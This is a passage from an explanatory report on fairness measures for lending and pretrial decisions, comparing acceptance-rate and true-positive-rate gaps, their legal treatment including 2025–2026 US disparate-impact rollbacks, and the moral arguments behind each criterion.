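A judge who detains people of the "backlash" type makes them reoffend, and the record then appears to justify the decision. Blandin and Kash call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They propose to count a person as qualified if at least one available decision would have been good for both sides, giving the person welfare of at least τ at a cost to the decision-maker of at most ρ. Here, only release is good for the defendant, and the judge wants no reoffending, so the qualified people are those who would not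 reoffend if released, whatever the judge actually decided.

The two definitions can give very different gaps. Suppose each group has 100 safe and 100 preventable people. In group A, the judge releases 80 safe people and detains everyone else. None of the 200 reoffends, so the recorded TPR is 80/200, or 0.40. In group B, the judge releases 50 safe people and 75 preventable ones, who reoffend and drop out of the denominator. The recorded TPR is 50/125, also 0.40. The counterfactual TPR is 0.80 in group A and 0.50 in group B, a gap of 30 percentage points. The recorded gap is zero only because the judge released 75 people in group B who went on to commit crimes.

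In the lending example, "qualified" is already defined counterfactually, as someone who would repay if they got the loan. The recorded outcome may not match that definition. Someone the bank turns down might borrow elsewhere at a much higher interest rate and default, although they would have repaid the bank. That person would be recorded as unqualified in a credit file, and many such cases in group B could produce the kind of error that reversed the gap above.

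To check for this, an auditor should find out which decision preceded each recorded outcome. If rejection could have affected the outcomes of rejected people, it is safest to treat those outcomes as missing. The auditor then faces the selective-labels problem again and can use the same bounds. The New York study avoided the problem by defining misconduct potential as what a defendant would do if released and estimating it only from defendants whom judges had released.

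### When equal TPRs correct biased training data

Biased records also affect the classifiers that lenders build from them. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that requiring equal TPRs can sometimes correct this effect. They study when a learner that chooses the classifier with the fewest errors on biased training data will find the one that is most accurate for the real population.

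The proof relies on strong assumptions. The best classifier accepts the same share of each group and has the same error rate η in each, with errors spread at random, so the true base rates are equal. Group A's data are accurate. In group B, which makes up a share r of the population, qualified people remain in the data with probability β₁ and unqualified people with probability β₀. The data then list each remaining qualified person as unqualified with probability ν. None of this depends on a person's other features, and the data are unlimited.

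Suppose group A has 600 people and group B has 200, and the best classifier accepts half of each group and is wrong 20% of the time. Of the 100 people it would accept in group B, 80 are qualified and 20 are not. If only a fifth of group B's qualified people remain in the data, those 100 people shrink to 16 qualified and 20 unqualified. Most of them are now unqualified, so an ordinary learner would make fewer recorded errors by rejecting everyone in group B.

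With an equal-TPR requirement, a learner that rejected all of group B would have to reject all of group A too, which would avoid 4 recorded errors in group B but add 180 in group A. The learner therefore chooses the best classifier, which still meets the requirement because its TPR in group B is 0.80 in the biased data as well. It accepts 16 of the 20 remaining qualified people, the same proportion as 80 of the original 100.

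In general, Blum and Stangl show that the requirement leads to the best classifier if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₁(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₀] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₀ − ηβ₁(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

If the first condition fails, rejecting everyone gives fewer recorded errors, and if the second fails, accepting everyone does. Both conditions hold at any level of bias if group B is at most a quarter of the population and the best classifier's error rate is below one third. Sharma and Deshpande later proved that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, and that they remain sufficient when error rates vary between people up to a limit of η.

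Statistical parity rules out the best classifier in this example because that classifier accepts half of group A but only 36 of the 120 people (30%) who remain in group B's data. Blum and Stangl show that people missing from the data can cause this failure even if the best classifier makes no errors.

Sharma and Deshpande go too far in saying that statistical parity has similar limitations when the only problem is wrong labels. Wrong labels do not change anyone's features, so the best classifier still accepts equal shares of the two groups. The paper's conditions for statistical parity then reduce to 2rν(1 − η) < 1 − 2η, the same condition as for equal opportunity. The paper also gives conditions for data with missing people. The example above meets them, but the result could hold there only if the learner measured acceptance rates in the original population.

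A bank could rely on this theorem only if it had independent grounds to think that the groups' true base rates were equal and that the errors in its records were unrelated to applicants' features. In the running example, the true base rates are 0.60 and 0.30, so the theorem does not apply. It would not apply to the faulty file either, because all 60 errors concerned people the bank had rejected. If the bank trained a new classifier on that file and required equal measured TPRs, the requirement would push the classifier to accept a smaller share of group B's qualified applicants or a larger share of group A's, and the true TPR gap would grow.

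## What a gap shows about unfair treatment

With reliable outcomes and a large enough sample, an auditor can be confident that the bank accepts group A's applicants more often than group B's, and that it also accepts qualified applicants from group A more often than qualified applicants from group B. Neither gap by itself shows that the bank holds group B to a stricter standard, because a bank that applies the same standard to everyone will usually have both gaps if the groups differ in how likely their members are to repay.

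### One threshold, two gaps

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) raise this objection to every fairness measure calculated from a confusion matrix. For example, suppose a bank's data divide applicants into people with an 80% chance of repaying and people with a 20% chance. The bank correctly scores them 0.8 and 0.2 and accepts everyone who scores at least 0.5. Each group has 600 applicants. Two thirds of group A have the high score, compared with one sixth of group B.

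| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8 (accepted) | 400, of whom 320 are qualified | 100, of whom 80 are qualified | |
| Score 0.2 (rejected) | 200, of whom 40 are qualified | 500, of whom 100 are qualified | |
| Base rate | 360/600 = 0.60 | 180/600 = 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Acceptance rate | 400/600 = 0.67 | 100/600 = 0.17 | 0.50 |
| True-positive rate | 320/360 = 0.89 | 80/180 = 0.44 | 0.44 |
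| Share qualified among the accepted | 320/400 = 0.80 | 80/100 = 0.80 | 0 |

The base rates are the same as in the running example, but both gaps are much larger. Yet the bank treats any two people with the same score alike, and people with the same score have the same chance of repaying in both groups. The TPR gap arises because more than half of group B's qualified people have the low score, compared with one in nine of group A's. The bank could close either gap only by rejecting people with an 80% chance of repaying or accepting people with a 20% chance.

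Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. A bank's standard is visible at the margin, among the applicants who only just pass or fail. Acceptance rates and TPRs also count applicants far from the margin, so they depend on how many applicants in each group are clearly safe or clearly risky.

Corbett-Davies and Goel defend using a single threshold for both groups. They argue that if mistakes are equally harmful whoever they affect, the best decision about each person depends only on their chance of repaying. A bank that set a different threshold for each group would turn down some applicants while accepting riskier ones from the other group. They acknowledge exceptions, such as when mistakes harm some people more than others, when a lender cannot afford to fund everyone who meets the standard, or when a decision greatly affects third parties.

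Corbett-Davies and Goel found that risk was distributed differently among Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. If release counts as acceptance and judges detained everyone above a single risk level, the TPR would be lower for Black defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel attribute the difference in reoffending to past social and economic discrimination, but they think it is misleading to call an algorithm unfair for detecting that difference accurately. Their argument depends on how well arrests measure offending.

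A TPR can also change when the standard stays the same. In another of their hypothetical examples, prosecutors begin charging many Black people with minor drug offences, and judges release them before trial because they are unlikely to commit violence. The TPR for Black defendants rises, even though the new policy makes Black people worse off.

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) repeated the objection in an expanded version of the paper. They mention a failed 2019 Idaho bill that would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups.

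### A double standard with no gap

A bank can also hold one group to a stricter standard and have no gap in acceptance rates or true-positive rates. Suppose each group has 400 applicants and the scores are again accurate. In group A, 200 people score 0.6 and 200 score 0.3. In group B, 200 score 0.9, 100 score 0.6 and 100 score 0.3. The bank sets a threshold of 0.5 for group A and 0.8 for group B.

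The classifier accepts 200 people from each group, so the acceptance-rate gap is zero. It accepts 120 of group A's 180 qualified applicants and 180 of group B's 270, so the true-positive rate is 0.67 in both groups. But it rejects 100 people in group B who are exactly as likely to repay as the 200 people it accepts in group A.

The repayment rates are a clue, since 90% of group B's borrowers repay and only 60% of group A's, but they are not proof either. A bank with a single threshold of 0.5 would have had the same rates if the 100 people in group B who scored 0.6 had scored 0.3 instead.

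An auditor has to compare people who are equally likely to repay to detect a double standard. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proposes a measure based on this idea. It measures how far the classifier's decisions depart from those produced by applying one fixed threshold to everyone's true probability of repaying. Nobody observes the true probabilities, so an auditor has to estimate them and rely on the estimates.

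### Poor features and the cost of uncertainty

The objection assumes the bank's score is accurate, but a score can be right on average and still leave out useful information about one group. In the first example, 500 people in group B score 0.2, and 100 of them are qualified. Suppose records of rent payments, which the bank does not collect, would divide these 500 into 100 people with a 70% chance of repaying and 400 with a 7.5% chance. With those records and the same threshold, the bank would accept 200 people from group B instead of 100, and 150 of those 200 would be qualified. Group B's TPR would rise from 0.44 to 0.83, and the TPR gap would fall from 0.44 to 0.06. The acceptance-rate gap would still be 0.33.

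Both versions of the score are calibrated, since the share of people who repay at each score equals the score. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that calibration is not enough. They give the example of redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans based on neighbourhood. A bank that wanted to avoid Black borrowers could score people only by postcode and ignore their incomes and credit histories. If Black and white residents of each area defaulted at the same rate, the scores would be calibrated, but the bank would turn away creditworthy Black applicants who lived in high-risk areas.

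Ignoring group membership can also make a score misleading. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A judge who applied the same cut-off to women and men would in effect hold women to a stricter standard.

However, Corbett-Davies and Goel deny that a gap is a sign of poor data. They measured how well their own risk estimates ranked people, using the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffends scores higher than a randomly chosen person who does not. That probability was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so the estimates were about equally informative for both groups despite the gap. They then made the estimates for Black defendants worse by grouping low-risk and high-risk people together and giving them all the average score. The gap closed when the probability had fallen to 0.57, which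 is barely better than guessing.

This experiment shows that a small gap can result from bad information, but not that the original information was good. A probability of about 0.75 leaves many mistakes in both groups, and better features might reduce the gap, as the rent records would. An auditor who finds a TPR gap therefore has good reason to ask what data the bank could have used.

Hardt and colleagues make a different reply, which applies even if the score is the best the bank can currently produce. The bank rejects 100 qualified people in group B because it cannot distinguish them from 400 people who would default. Because of such uncertainty, it denies loans to 56% of group B's qualified applicants, compared with 11% of group A's. Requiring equal TPRs would shift the burden of this uncertainty to the bank. Hardt and colleagues think the bank should bear it, because the bank can invest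 in better predictions and the applicants cannot.

This argument is about who should bear the losses from mistakes, and it can justify closing a gap even if the bank has applied the same standard to everyone. But if the bank accepted more people with a score of 0.2, four fifths of them would default. The bank would lose money, and the people who defaulted could end up worse off too.

### Two causal stories with the same data

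Hardt and colleagues proved that no measure, however sophisticated, can always tell fair gaps from unfair ones if it uses only people's groups, their outcomes, and their scores or decisions. They proved this by constructing two situations that seem very different morally but produce identical data.

A lender might score applicants on two features. One is the applicant's financial record, which is related to group membership only through whether the person will repay. The other is the language they speak at home, which reveals their group but has no further connection with repayment. Because one group repays more often, including language makes the score more accurate, but the lender then marks people down for belonging to the other group.

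The second lender scores applicants using only income. Incomes differ between the groups, but a person's chance of repaying depends only on their income. Two people with the same income get the same score, whichever group they belong to.

To make the data match, let g be 1 for group A and −1 for group B, and let y be 1 for someone who would repay and −1 for someone who would default. The groups are the same size. For the first lender,

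P(Y = y | g) = 1/(1 + e^(−2gy)),

so 88% of group A would repay and 12% of group B. The financial record is x = y + noise, where the noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The probability of y given the group is proportional to e^(gy), and the probability density of x given y is proportional to e^(xy), apart from factors that do not involve y. Multiplying them gives e^((g + x)y). The most accurate score is therefore r = g + x, and

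P(Y = 1 | r) = 1/(1 + e^(−2r)).

Once r is known, group membership adds nothing to the prediction.

For the second lender, the score r is income on a suitable scale. If income has the same distribution within each group as the first lender's score, and the chance of repaying depends on income by the same formula, then each combination of group, score and outcome occurs equally often for both lenders.

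If each lender accepts everyone with r above 0, the acceptance rates are 0.92 for group A and 0.08 for group B, and the TPRs are 0.98 and 0.50. The gaps of 0.84 and 0.48 are the same for the lender that penalises people for their group and the lender that looks only at income. Any other measure calculated from the same data would also be the same for both lenders.

To satisfy equalized odds, the first lender could stop using language in its decisions, but the second would have to treat people with the same income differently depending on their group.

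Even data on all the features would not be enough, because in this construction the number for income equals the sum of the numbers for language and financial record. The auditor also has to know what the features mean and how they are causally related. The proof does not rule out learning this from other evidence, such as how the lender chose its features. Hardt and colleagues conclude that their criterion cannot prove that a classifier is fair or unfair. They recommend using it to find possible problems to investigate further.

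### Acceptance-rate gaps in discrimination law

A gap often plays a similar role in discrimination law. A decision-maker may have to justify a practice that produces a large difference in acceptance rates, but the difference is lawful if the justification is good enough. Bargh and colleagues note that one reason to start with acceptance rates is that they require no outcome data.

The leading American case is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test, which disproportionately excluded Black workers. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because neither requirement was significantly related to job performance. Lawyers call this kind of liability "disparate impact". Corbett-Davies and Goel stress that it covers only unjustified disparities,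 so the education requirement would have been lawful if the job had needed it.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination, now sets out three steps for such a claim. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department, summarises them:

1. The person bringing the claim must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
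2. The employer must show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the person can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The arguments about thresholds and features fit into these steps. If the two-score example were about hiring, the employer could argue at the second step that its score predicted performance equally well in both groups. A rejected applicant could reply at the third step that another feature, like the rent records, would identify more of group B's qualified people at no extra cost.

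The 80% rule, officially the four-fifths rule, is a guide to the first step. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four fifths of the highest group rate. They can also find adverse impact when the difference is smaller but statistically and practically significant, and can disregard a larger difference based on very few people.

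*Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* warns that the four-fifths rule is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that it flags some practices unnecessarily and misses others. An employer that selects five of ten men and three of ten women fails with a ratio of 0.6, though the difference could easily be chance. One that selects 50% of 10,000 men and 42% of 10,000 women passes with a ratio of 0.84. The rule also cannot distinguish between causes of a gap. In the two-score example, the ratio is 0.25, half that of the running example, even though the decision-maker applies a single threshold to accurate scores.

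New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to obtain an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates a similar ratio, called the "impact ratio", by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.25 can comply by publishing it.

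The European Union's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits "indirect discrimination" in employment and in services offered to the public, including loans. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Claimants do not have to prove intent. Once they establish facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must prove that there was none.

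EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), a sex discrimination case, the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected workers from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. The court thought this gap looked too small to suggest discrimination, but said a smaller gap could do so if it persisted for a long time.

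### American federal enforcement in late 2026

The US government has largely abandoned disparate-impact enforcement. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, decided to stop investigations based on it.

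On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines were unconstitutional. It reasoned that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid those results. Under its interpretation, an employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. The Justice Department says employers can now use practices such as aptitude tests, criminal background checks and SAT scores without fear of violating Title VII merely because the results differ between groups.

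In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court held that an unjustified impact could be unlawful even without discriminatory intent. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, there would be liability only where the gap and the surrounding facts indicate a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. That requirement makes the claim much harder to prove, because applying a single threshold to an accurate score can produce a large gap without any such intent.

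Other agencies have changed their rules on discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions in December 2025. The Transportation Department announced a similar change in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), as did the Education Department in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule with the same effect at the health department. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact cases (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

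In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, its rule on equal access to credit. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development organisations sued on 29 October 2026 over the bureau's decision to eliminate or narrow three protections in the regulation.

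Official data may become scarcer too. In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop requiring employers to report how many workers they have by race and sex. These reports do not contain acceptance rates, but they can show where to look for a disparity.

The statute has not changed. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) says that the June opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still be liable. The EEOC has sent a proposal to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Withdrawing them would not end Title VII claims, because the EEOC can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting.

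A lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* confirms that workers and job applicants can still bring their own cases. Some states, including Illinois and California, also have broader disparate-impact laws. An employer whose selection ratio is 0.25 is now unlikely to face a federal investigation for that alone, but it may still have to justify its score in court.

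## Choosing between acceptance rates and true-positive rates

*On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (2017) points out that statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds all compare people who are alike in some respect, and that the criteria differ only in what that respect is. To know which gap it needs to justify, a bank has to decide whether an applicant who would default has the same claim to a loan as one who would repay.

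### What people deserve

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, show what each criterion assumes about this. They borrow from economists' models of equality of opportunity, which separate a person's circumstances, such as race or parents' wealth, from the factors for which it is acceptable to hold the person accountable. Each person has a deserved utility d, which depends only on the accountable factors, and an actual utility a. The advantage that a classifier gives the person is

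u = a − d.

A principle named after the philosopher John Rawls requires that people with the same d have the same chance of each level of u, whatever their circumstances.

Suppose a is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. If everyone has the same d, the principle requires statistical parity. If d equals the outcome, so that qualified people deserve 1 and unqualified people deserve 0, it requires equalized odds. Equal opportunity makes the same requirement as equalized odds, but only for people who deserve 1.

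On this reading, the acceptance-rate gap measures how much the groups differ in how far they fall short of what they deserve, assuming every applicant deserves a loan. The TPR gap measures the same difference, assuming only qualified applicants deserve one. In the second case, unqualified applicants get more than they deserve, by 0.20 in group A and 0.10 in group B.

Heidari and colleagues do not say which assumption is right, but they warn that equalized odds is valid only if people with the same outcome are equally deserving, and that past injustice may have affected the outcomes.

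However, their medical illustration of statistical parity does not fit that criterion. An invasive examination is worth 1 to patients who have a disease and −1 to those who do not, while avoiding it is worth −1 and 1 respectively. All patients deserve the same utility, but the utility they get depends on whether the decision was right for them. The principle would therefore require equal accuracy in each group and would allow examination rates to differ. Statistical parity needs the further assumption that acceptance is worth the same to everybody.

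Some philosophical positions reject both criteria. In a classification that Heidari and colleagues take from the philosopher Richard Arneson, libertarians hold that a business may do as it likes with what it legitimately owns, so neither gap would give a rejected applicant grounds for complaint. A stricter position, formal equality of opportunity or "careers open to talents", forbids a bank from counting race or sex against an applicant but permits any gap that arises because one group had less chance to acquire the relevant qualifications. The arguments below are for people who think a bank owes applicants more than this.

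### Doubting the data

One argument for comparing acceptance rates is that the recorded outcomes may not be trustworthy. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish what a decision-maker wants to know about people from what it can observe. A college may want to know how able its applicants are, but it sees only their grades and test scores, so it has to assume something about ability.

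The college could assume that "what you see is what you get", meaning that grades and scores are accurate enough to compare applicants. Or it could assume that "we're all equal", meaning that ability has nearly the same distribution in every group, so any large difference in scores between groups comes from how the tests measure ability. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions in the SAT, an American admissions test, may not measure ability equally well for African-American students.

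*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) restates the two assumptions as conditions on outcomes. If Y′ is the true outcome and Y the recorded one, taking the data at face value means Y′ = Y, and assuming that groups are alike means Y′ is independent of group membership. Both assumptions can hold only if the groups' recorded base rates are equal. With recorded base rates of 0.60 and 0.30, the two groups could be alike only if at least 300 of the 2,000 records were wrong.

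An auditor who believed this would learn little from a TPR gap calculated from those records. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends statistical parity when biased measurement makes the outcome untrustworthy. But distrusting the data is not enough to justify equal acceptance rates. The groups might still differ, though by less than the records suggest, and even a perfect classifier would then accept them at different rates. Friedler and colleagues accept this and show that if the groups really differ, equalising their results discriminates against the group that performs better.

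### Real differences with unjust causes

Friedler and colleagues also allow a second reading of "we're all equal". On this reading, the groups may differ, but the decision-maker should treat them as if they did not, because the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. Only this reading fits the running example, where the recorded outcomes are correct.

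The mathematics is the same on both readings, but Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) argue in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* that the moral reasons differ. They distinguish a person's innate potential, the abilities the person develops, and the measurements a decision-maker takes. "Measurement bias" distorts the measurements, while "life's bias" affects how far people realise their potential.

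In an example from Reuben Binns, women have repaid loans less often than men. The cause may be measurement bias, where lenders were more lenient with men who paid late, so equally reliable women have worse credit histories. It may instead be life's bias, where women are more likely to be single parents, which makes repayment harder. Either way, women lose loans because of something they are not responsible for, so the same moral argument seems to support equal acceptance rates in both cases.

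But not all inequalities are unjust, and philosophers disagree about which ones are. Luck egalitarians object to inequalities for which people are not responsible. Rawls accepted inequalities that reflect natural talent and motivation, provided that social class does not shape them and that institutions do as much as possible for the least advantaged. Some philosophers think it is never unjust for parents to read bedtime stories to their children, even if this raises the children's test scores. People with different theories of justice can therefore agree on all the facts about a bank's applicants and still disagree about whether the bank should equalise acceptance rates.

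Luck egalitarianism also suggests how a bank could choose whom to accept. The economist John Roemer proposed judging people's effort by their rank within their own group. In an example from Heidari and colleagues, Alice has five years of education and Anna three, while Ben has seven and Bob five. On Roemer's view, Alice and Ben should have the same job prospects because each ranks first among applicants of their sex. A bank that applied this idea could accept the 42% of each group with the highest scores, who seem most likely to repay. It would make as many loans as now and satisfy statistical parity.

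These arguments suggest the rule that statistical parity should be required if and only if the groups have the same innate potential and either measurement bias or unjust life's bias has created a gap between them. Hertweck and colleagues consider this rule plausible but reject it because of two hypothetical cases.

The case against the "if" concerns a painful disorder that shortens life. Every fetus would be at equal risk if discrimination had not left mothers in one group too poor to move away from factories whose pollution makes the disorder more likely. A treatment before birth cures the disorder but causes regular migraines. If doctors could predict the disorder perfectly, they would treat that group more often, and nobody would have reason to want a different decision. To equalise treatment rates, doctors would have to leave an affected child untreated or give a healthy one migraines.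 The difference in risk between the groups is unjust, but equalising treatment rates would only add to the harm.

In this case, doctors treat every affected child in both groups, so the TPR gap is correctly zero. The case is convincing because the treatment benefits only children with the disorder. A loan is similar to the extent that default harms the borrower.

The case against the "only if" concerns rescue drones in a flood. A drone sent to the crowded city is more likely to save someone than one sent to the suburbs, so a system that maximised lives saved might make city residents ten times more likely to be rescued. Suppose that one group lives mostly in the suburbs, by choice and without any injustice. Hertweck and colleagues argue that its members need rescue as much as anyone and should have the same chance of it, although they would accept a compromise between equal chances and saving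 more lives. They consider this case less secure than the other. Their argument supports equal chances of rescue, which equal drone coverage would achieve only if drones were equally successful in both places. The case still gives a reason to count everybody, and that reason does not depend on past injustice or bad data.

### Careful selection in one group and careless selection in the other

The best-known objection to statistical parity is that a decision-maker can satisfy it by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other. Dwork and colleagues raised it in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), describing firms that apparently invited enough minority candidates to interviews to satisfy an audit but took less care to invite the strongest ones. An employer could even choose weak candidates deliberately to build a case for discriminating later. Hardt and colleagues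 add that the same pattern can arise without malice if one group has little training data.

Suppose the bank keeps its present decisions for group A and picks 560 of group B's applicants at random. The acceptance rate is then 0.56 in both groups, but 86% of group A's borrowers will repay, compared with about 30% of group B's. The TPR gap would reveal that the bank selects less carefully in group B, because the TPR would be 0.80 in group A and about 0.56 in group B.

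Equal TPRs do not rule out careless selection either. If the bank picked 800 of group B's applicants at random, about 240 of the 300 qualified ones would get loans. The TPR would be 0.80 in both groups, but 70% of group B's borrowers would default. Equalized odds would exclude this policy, because the FPR would be 0.80 in group B and 0.20 in group A. Statistical parity is easier to satisfy through random selection, since the bank would have to make fewer bad loans and would need no information about who is qualified.

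In response to the interview example, Friedler and colleagues argue that an auditor should look at who gets the job. If the firm hires only white candidates, its hiring rates will show the problem even though its invitation rates do not. A bank has no later stage to check, because the loan is the final decision. It could instead rank applicants within each group, as Roemer's view suggests, and check that borrowers from both groups repay at reasonable rates.

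The objection therefore shows that equal acceptance rates are not sufficient for fairness, but not that unequal rates are acceptable. In *Group Fairness*, Räz (2021) re-examined the arguments in Dwork's and Hardt's papers and found the case against statistical parity "rather weak".

Dwork and colleagues themselves describe a harm that statistical parity could prevent. Suppose a lender shows a good loan offer to people with high credit scores and a worse one to everyone else, and nearly all members of a minority see the worse offer. If the lender replaced that offer with a hostile message, it would drive away most of the minority and keep most of its other customers, while still treating people with similar scores alike.

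### Claims that depend on the outcome

The case for true-positive rates is that people who would repay a loan have a claim to it that others lack. Banks lend money expecting to get it back, so the ability to repay is a relevant reason to prefer one applicant to another. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) lists the standard objections to statistical parity, which ignores such differences: it is not meritocratic, it reduces efficiency, and it may amount to discrimination against qualified candidates.

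Defenders of equal TPRs also stress that a perfect classifier always satisfies their criterion. *FairReweighing* (2025), for example, adopts a general form of equalized odds for this reason. But "perfect" here means only matching the recorded outcomes. If lenders recorded women's late payments as defaults and overlooked men's, a classifier that matched those records would repeat the lenders' favouritism and still have a TPR gap of zero.

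Hardt and colleagues argue that the criterion also becomes easier to meet as prediction improves, which gives decision-makers a reason to collect better data. This is true when prediction is nearly perfect, since two TPRs above 0.95 cannot differ by more than 0.05. At lower TPRs, a gain in accuracy can widen the gap. If the bank identified 60 more of group A's qualified applicants, its TPR for that group would rise to 0.90 and the gap would double to 0.20. The incentive helps group B only if the bank has to close the gap and does so by improving its predictions for that group.

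Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, argue against seeking similar results for different groups at all. They say that where groups actually differ, similar results conflict with accurate ones, and that the conflict is worst where the differences are largest. A decision-maker that insists on similar results in such a case might as well use a quota instead of a prediction.

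This objection is serious against statistical parity but weak against equal opportunity. Poe and El Mestari say that accuracy and similarity are compatible only when the groups do not differ, but a perfect classifier has equal TPRs whatever the base rates. They also insist that facts about groups cannot by themselves establish what anyone ought to do. By the same reasoning, a difference in base rates does not by itself establish that a bank ought to reproduce that difference in its lending.

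Someone who takes the data at face value need not require equal true-positive rates. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), Binns notes that they could instead require calibration, or require that people with similar features get similar decisions.

The TPR gap also leaves out everyone who is unqualified, which in the running example is 1,100 of the 2,000 applicants. If a loan helps people even when they fail to repay it in full, group A gets more undeserved benefit because its FPR is higher, and the TPR gap does not measure this.

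The TPR gap also takes unequal base rates as given. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish "statistical bias", where the data misrepresent the world, from "societal bias", where the data accurately represent an unjust world. Suppose both groups start with a base rate of 0.60, but employers then underpay group B, so that only 300 of its 1,000 applicants can repay a loan. A bank with a TPR of 0.80 in both groups has no TPR gap before or after the change, although its loans to qualified people in group B fall from 480 to 240. If the FPRs are also equal, the change creates an acceptance-rate gap.

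That new gap would be a sign of real injustice, but the bank could not remedy it just by accepting more people, because applicants who cannot afford the repayments on their present wages would still default. The bank might do better to change what it offers. Mitchell and colleagues point out that lenders usually consider only whether to grant a loan, when they could also offer longer terms or lower interest.

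### Parity within legitimate subgroups

Conditional statistical parity is a middle course. It compares acceptance rates among people who share a feature that justifies different treatment, such as income or education level. In terms of deserved utility, it assumes that d depends only on that feature.

Suppose the bank's applicants fall into two income bands.

| | Group A: accepted | Group B: accepted | Gap |
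|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 476 of 700 (0.68) | 168 of 300 (0.56) | 0.12 |
| Lower income | 84 of 300 (0.28) | 112 of 700 (0.16) | 0.12 |
| All applicants | 560 of 1,000 (0.56) | 280 of 1,000 (0.28) | 0.28 |

*A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) gives a formula for the part of the overall gap that such a feature explains:

explained gap = Σ r(z) · [P(z | A) − P(z | B)],

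where z is an income band and r(z) is the acceptance rate that people in that band ought to have. If r(z) is the average of the two groups' rates, it is 0.62 in the higher band and 0.22 in the lower one. The explained gap is then 0.62 × 0.40 − 0.22 × 0.40 = 0.16, which leaves 0.12 unexplained. The survey counts only the unexplained part as discrimination.

This approach has a practical advantage over the TPR gap, because the bank knows everyone's income when it decides and does not have to wait for outcomes it may never see. It also allows for relevant differences that plain statistical parity ignores.

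Whether a gap counts as explained depends on which features are considered legitimate. If group B's incomes are low because employers discriminate, the 0.16 is explained only in the sense that the bank did not cause it. A bank could also make almost any gap disappear by adding more features. In the extreme case, it could compare only applicants with the same score, and a single threshold would then always pass the test, however inaccurate the score was. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) says that legal or subject experts should choose the features. They should choose them before anyone calculates the gaps, so that the results do not influence the choice.

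### Questions to ask before choosing

A decision-maker can work through these arguments as four questions:

1. What gives a person a claim to the benefit: need, likely success, or simply having applied?
2. Does the recorded outcome measure this, and does it do so equally well in each group?
3. If base rates differ, is injustice part of the cause, and would accepting more people help to repair it?
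4. Does any other feature justify treating people differently?

If the claim depends on the outcome and the records are reliable, the TPR gap is the better main measure. Otherwise, acceptance rates are better, compared within subgroups if the answer to the fourth question is yes. If the answer to both parts of the third question is yes, there is a case for equalising acceptance rates even when the records are reliable.

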